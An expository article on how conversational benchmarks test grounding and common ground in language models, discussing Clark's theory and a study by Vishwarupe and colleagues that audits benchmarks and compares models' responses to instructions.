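Four benchmarks fully test whether a model keeps context, two fully test grounding, and only one does both.

Suppose a user says early on, "I can't eat peanuts," and later, "Nuts are fine, by the way." A model that retains both sentences still has to find out whether the user means other nuts or has just withdrawn the restriction. A retention test would pass a model that could repeat either sentence, even if it never found this out.

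The count doesn't cover the whole field. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose 16 influential benchmarks, including general examinations not designed for conversation, and the audit doesn't include several of the 2026 tests of agreement and shared information. The coders also judged each benchmark by what its documents promise. They gave the puzzle game full marks for measuring how the partners share the work of repair, but the passage they quote as evidence mentions repair but not who does it. The eight features come mainly from research on human-computer interaction, as the researchers acknowledge, so a different starting point would have produced a different list.

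These measures can still be useful, because every measure of understanding between people is a proxy too. Clark's theory offers a way to choose better ones by directing attention to the evidence each partner has and the work each partner does, both of which researchers can record. For a study they propose, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest dividing the number of corrections the user starts by the number the system starts. They would also interview users afterwards to see whether they can say what the system did, what it chose and why. A researcher could then compare the user's account with what the system goes on to act on. Where the two differ, the partners had false common ground, even if the transcript showed no misunderstanding.

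### Explaining a model and judging a conversation

In people, a pact is an agreement that both partners remember and expect each other to honour. A model might shorten its descriptions because it has formed a pact with its partner, but it might also be following an instruction to be brief or copying the last message. Telling these apart takes experiments that change one possible cause at a time, for example by replacing the partner or hiding part of the history. Even then, the process inside the model may have little in common with the human one. Doubts about whether models have beliefs matter a great deal here, because a pact depends on what each partner expects of the other.

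They matter much less to someone who wants to know whether the user and the system came away with the same arrangement, whether the user had good evidence of that, and how much work it took. Answering these questions requires the user to have beliefs and the system to behave reliably. The answers depend on the model, its instructions, the software around it and the user.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two clinical assistants built on the same model. When asked whether two drugs interact, one answers directly. The other has instructions to ask first about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies, and won't commit to an answer without them. Examining the model alone can't distinguish the two assistants, but a doctor would have very different conversations with them.

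The effect of such instructions also depends on the model. In an experiment with medical, legal and technical questions, Vishwarupe and colleagues told three models to state their assumptions and uncertainties and suggest ways to check the answer. They scored how well each reply helped the user check the answer on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2 with the instruction, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. So the theory can help show where the partners in a conversation stopped understanding each other, but a developer needs further tests to learn whether to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or show users more of what the system has taken as settled.
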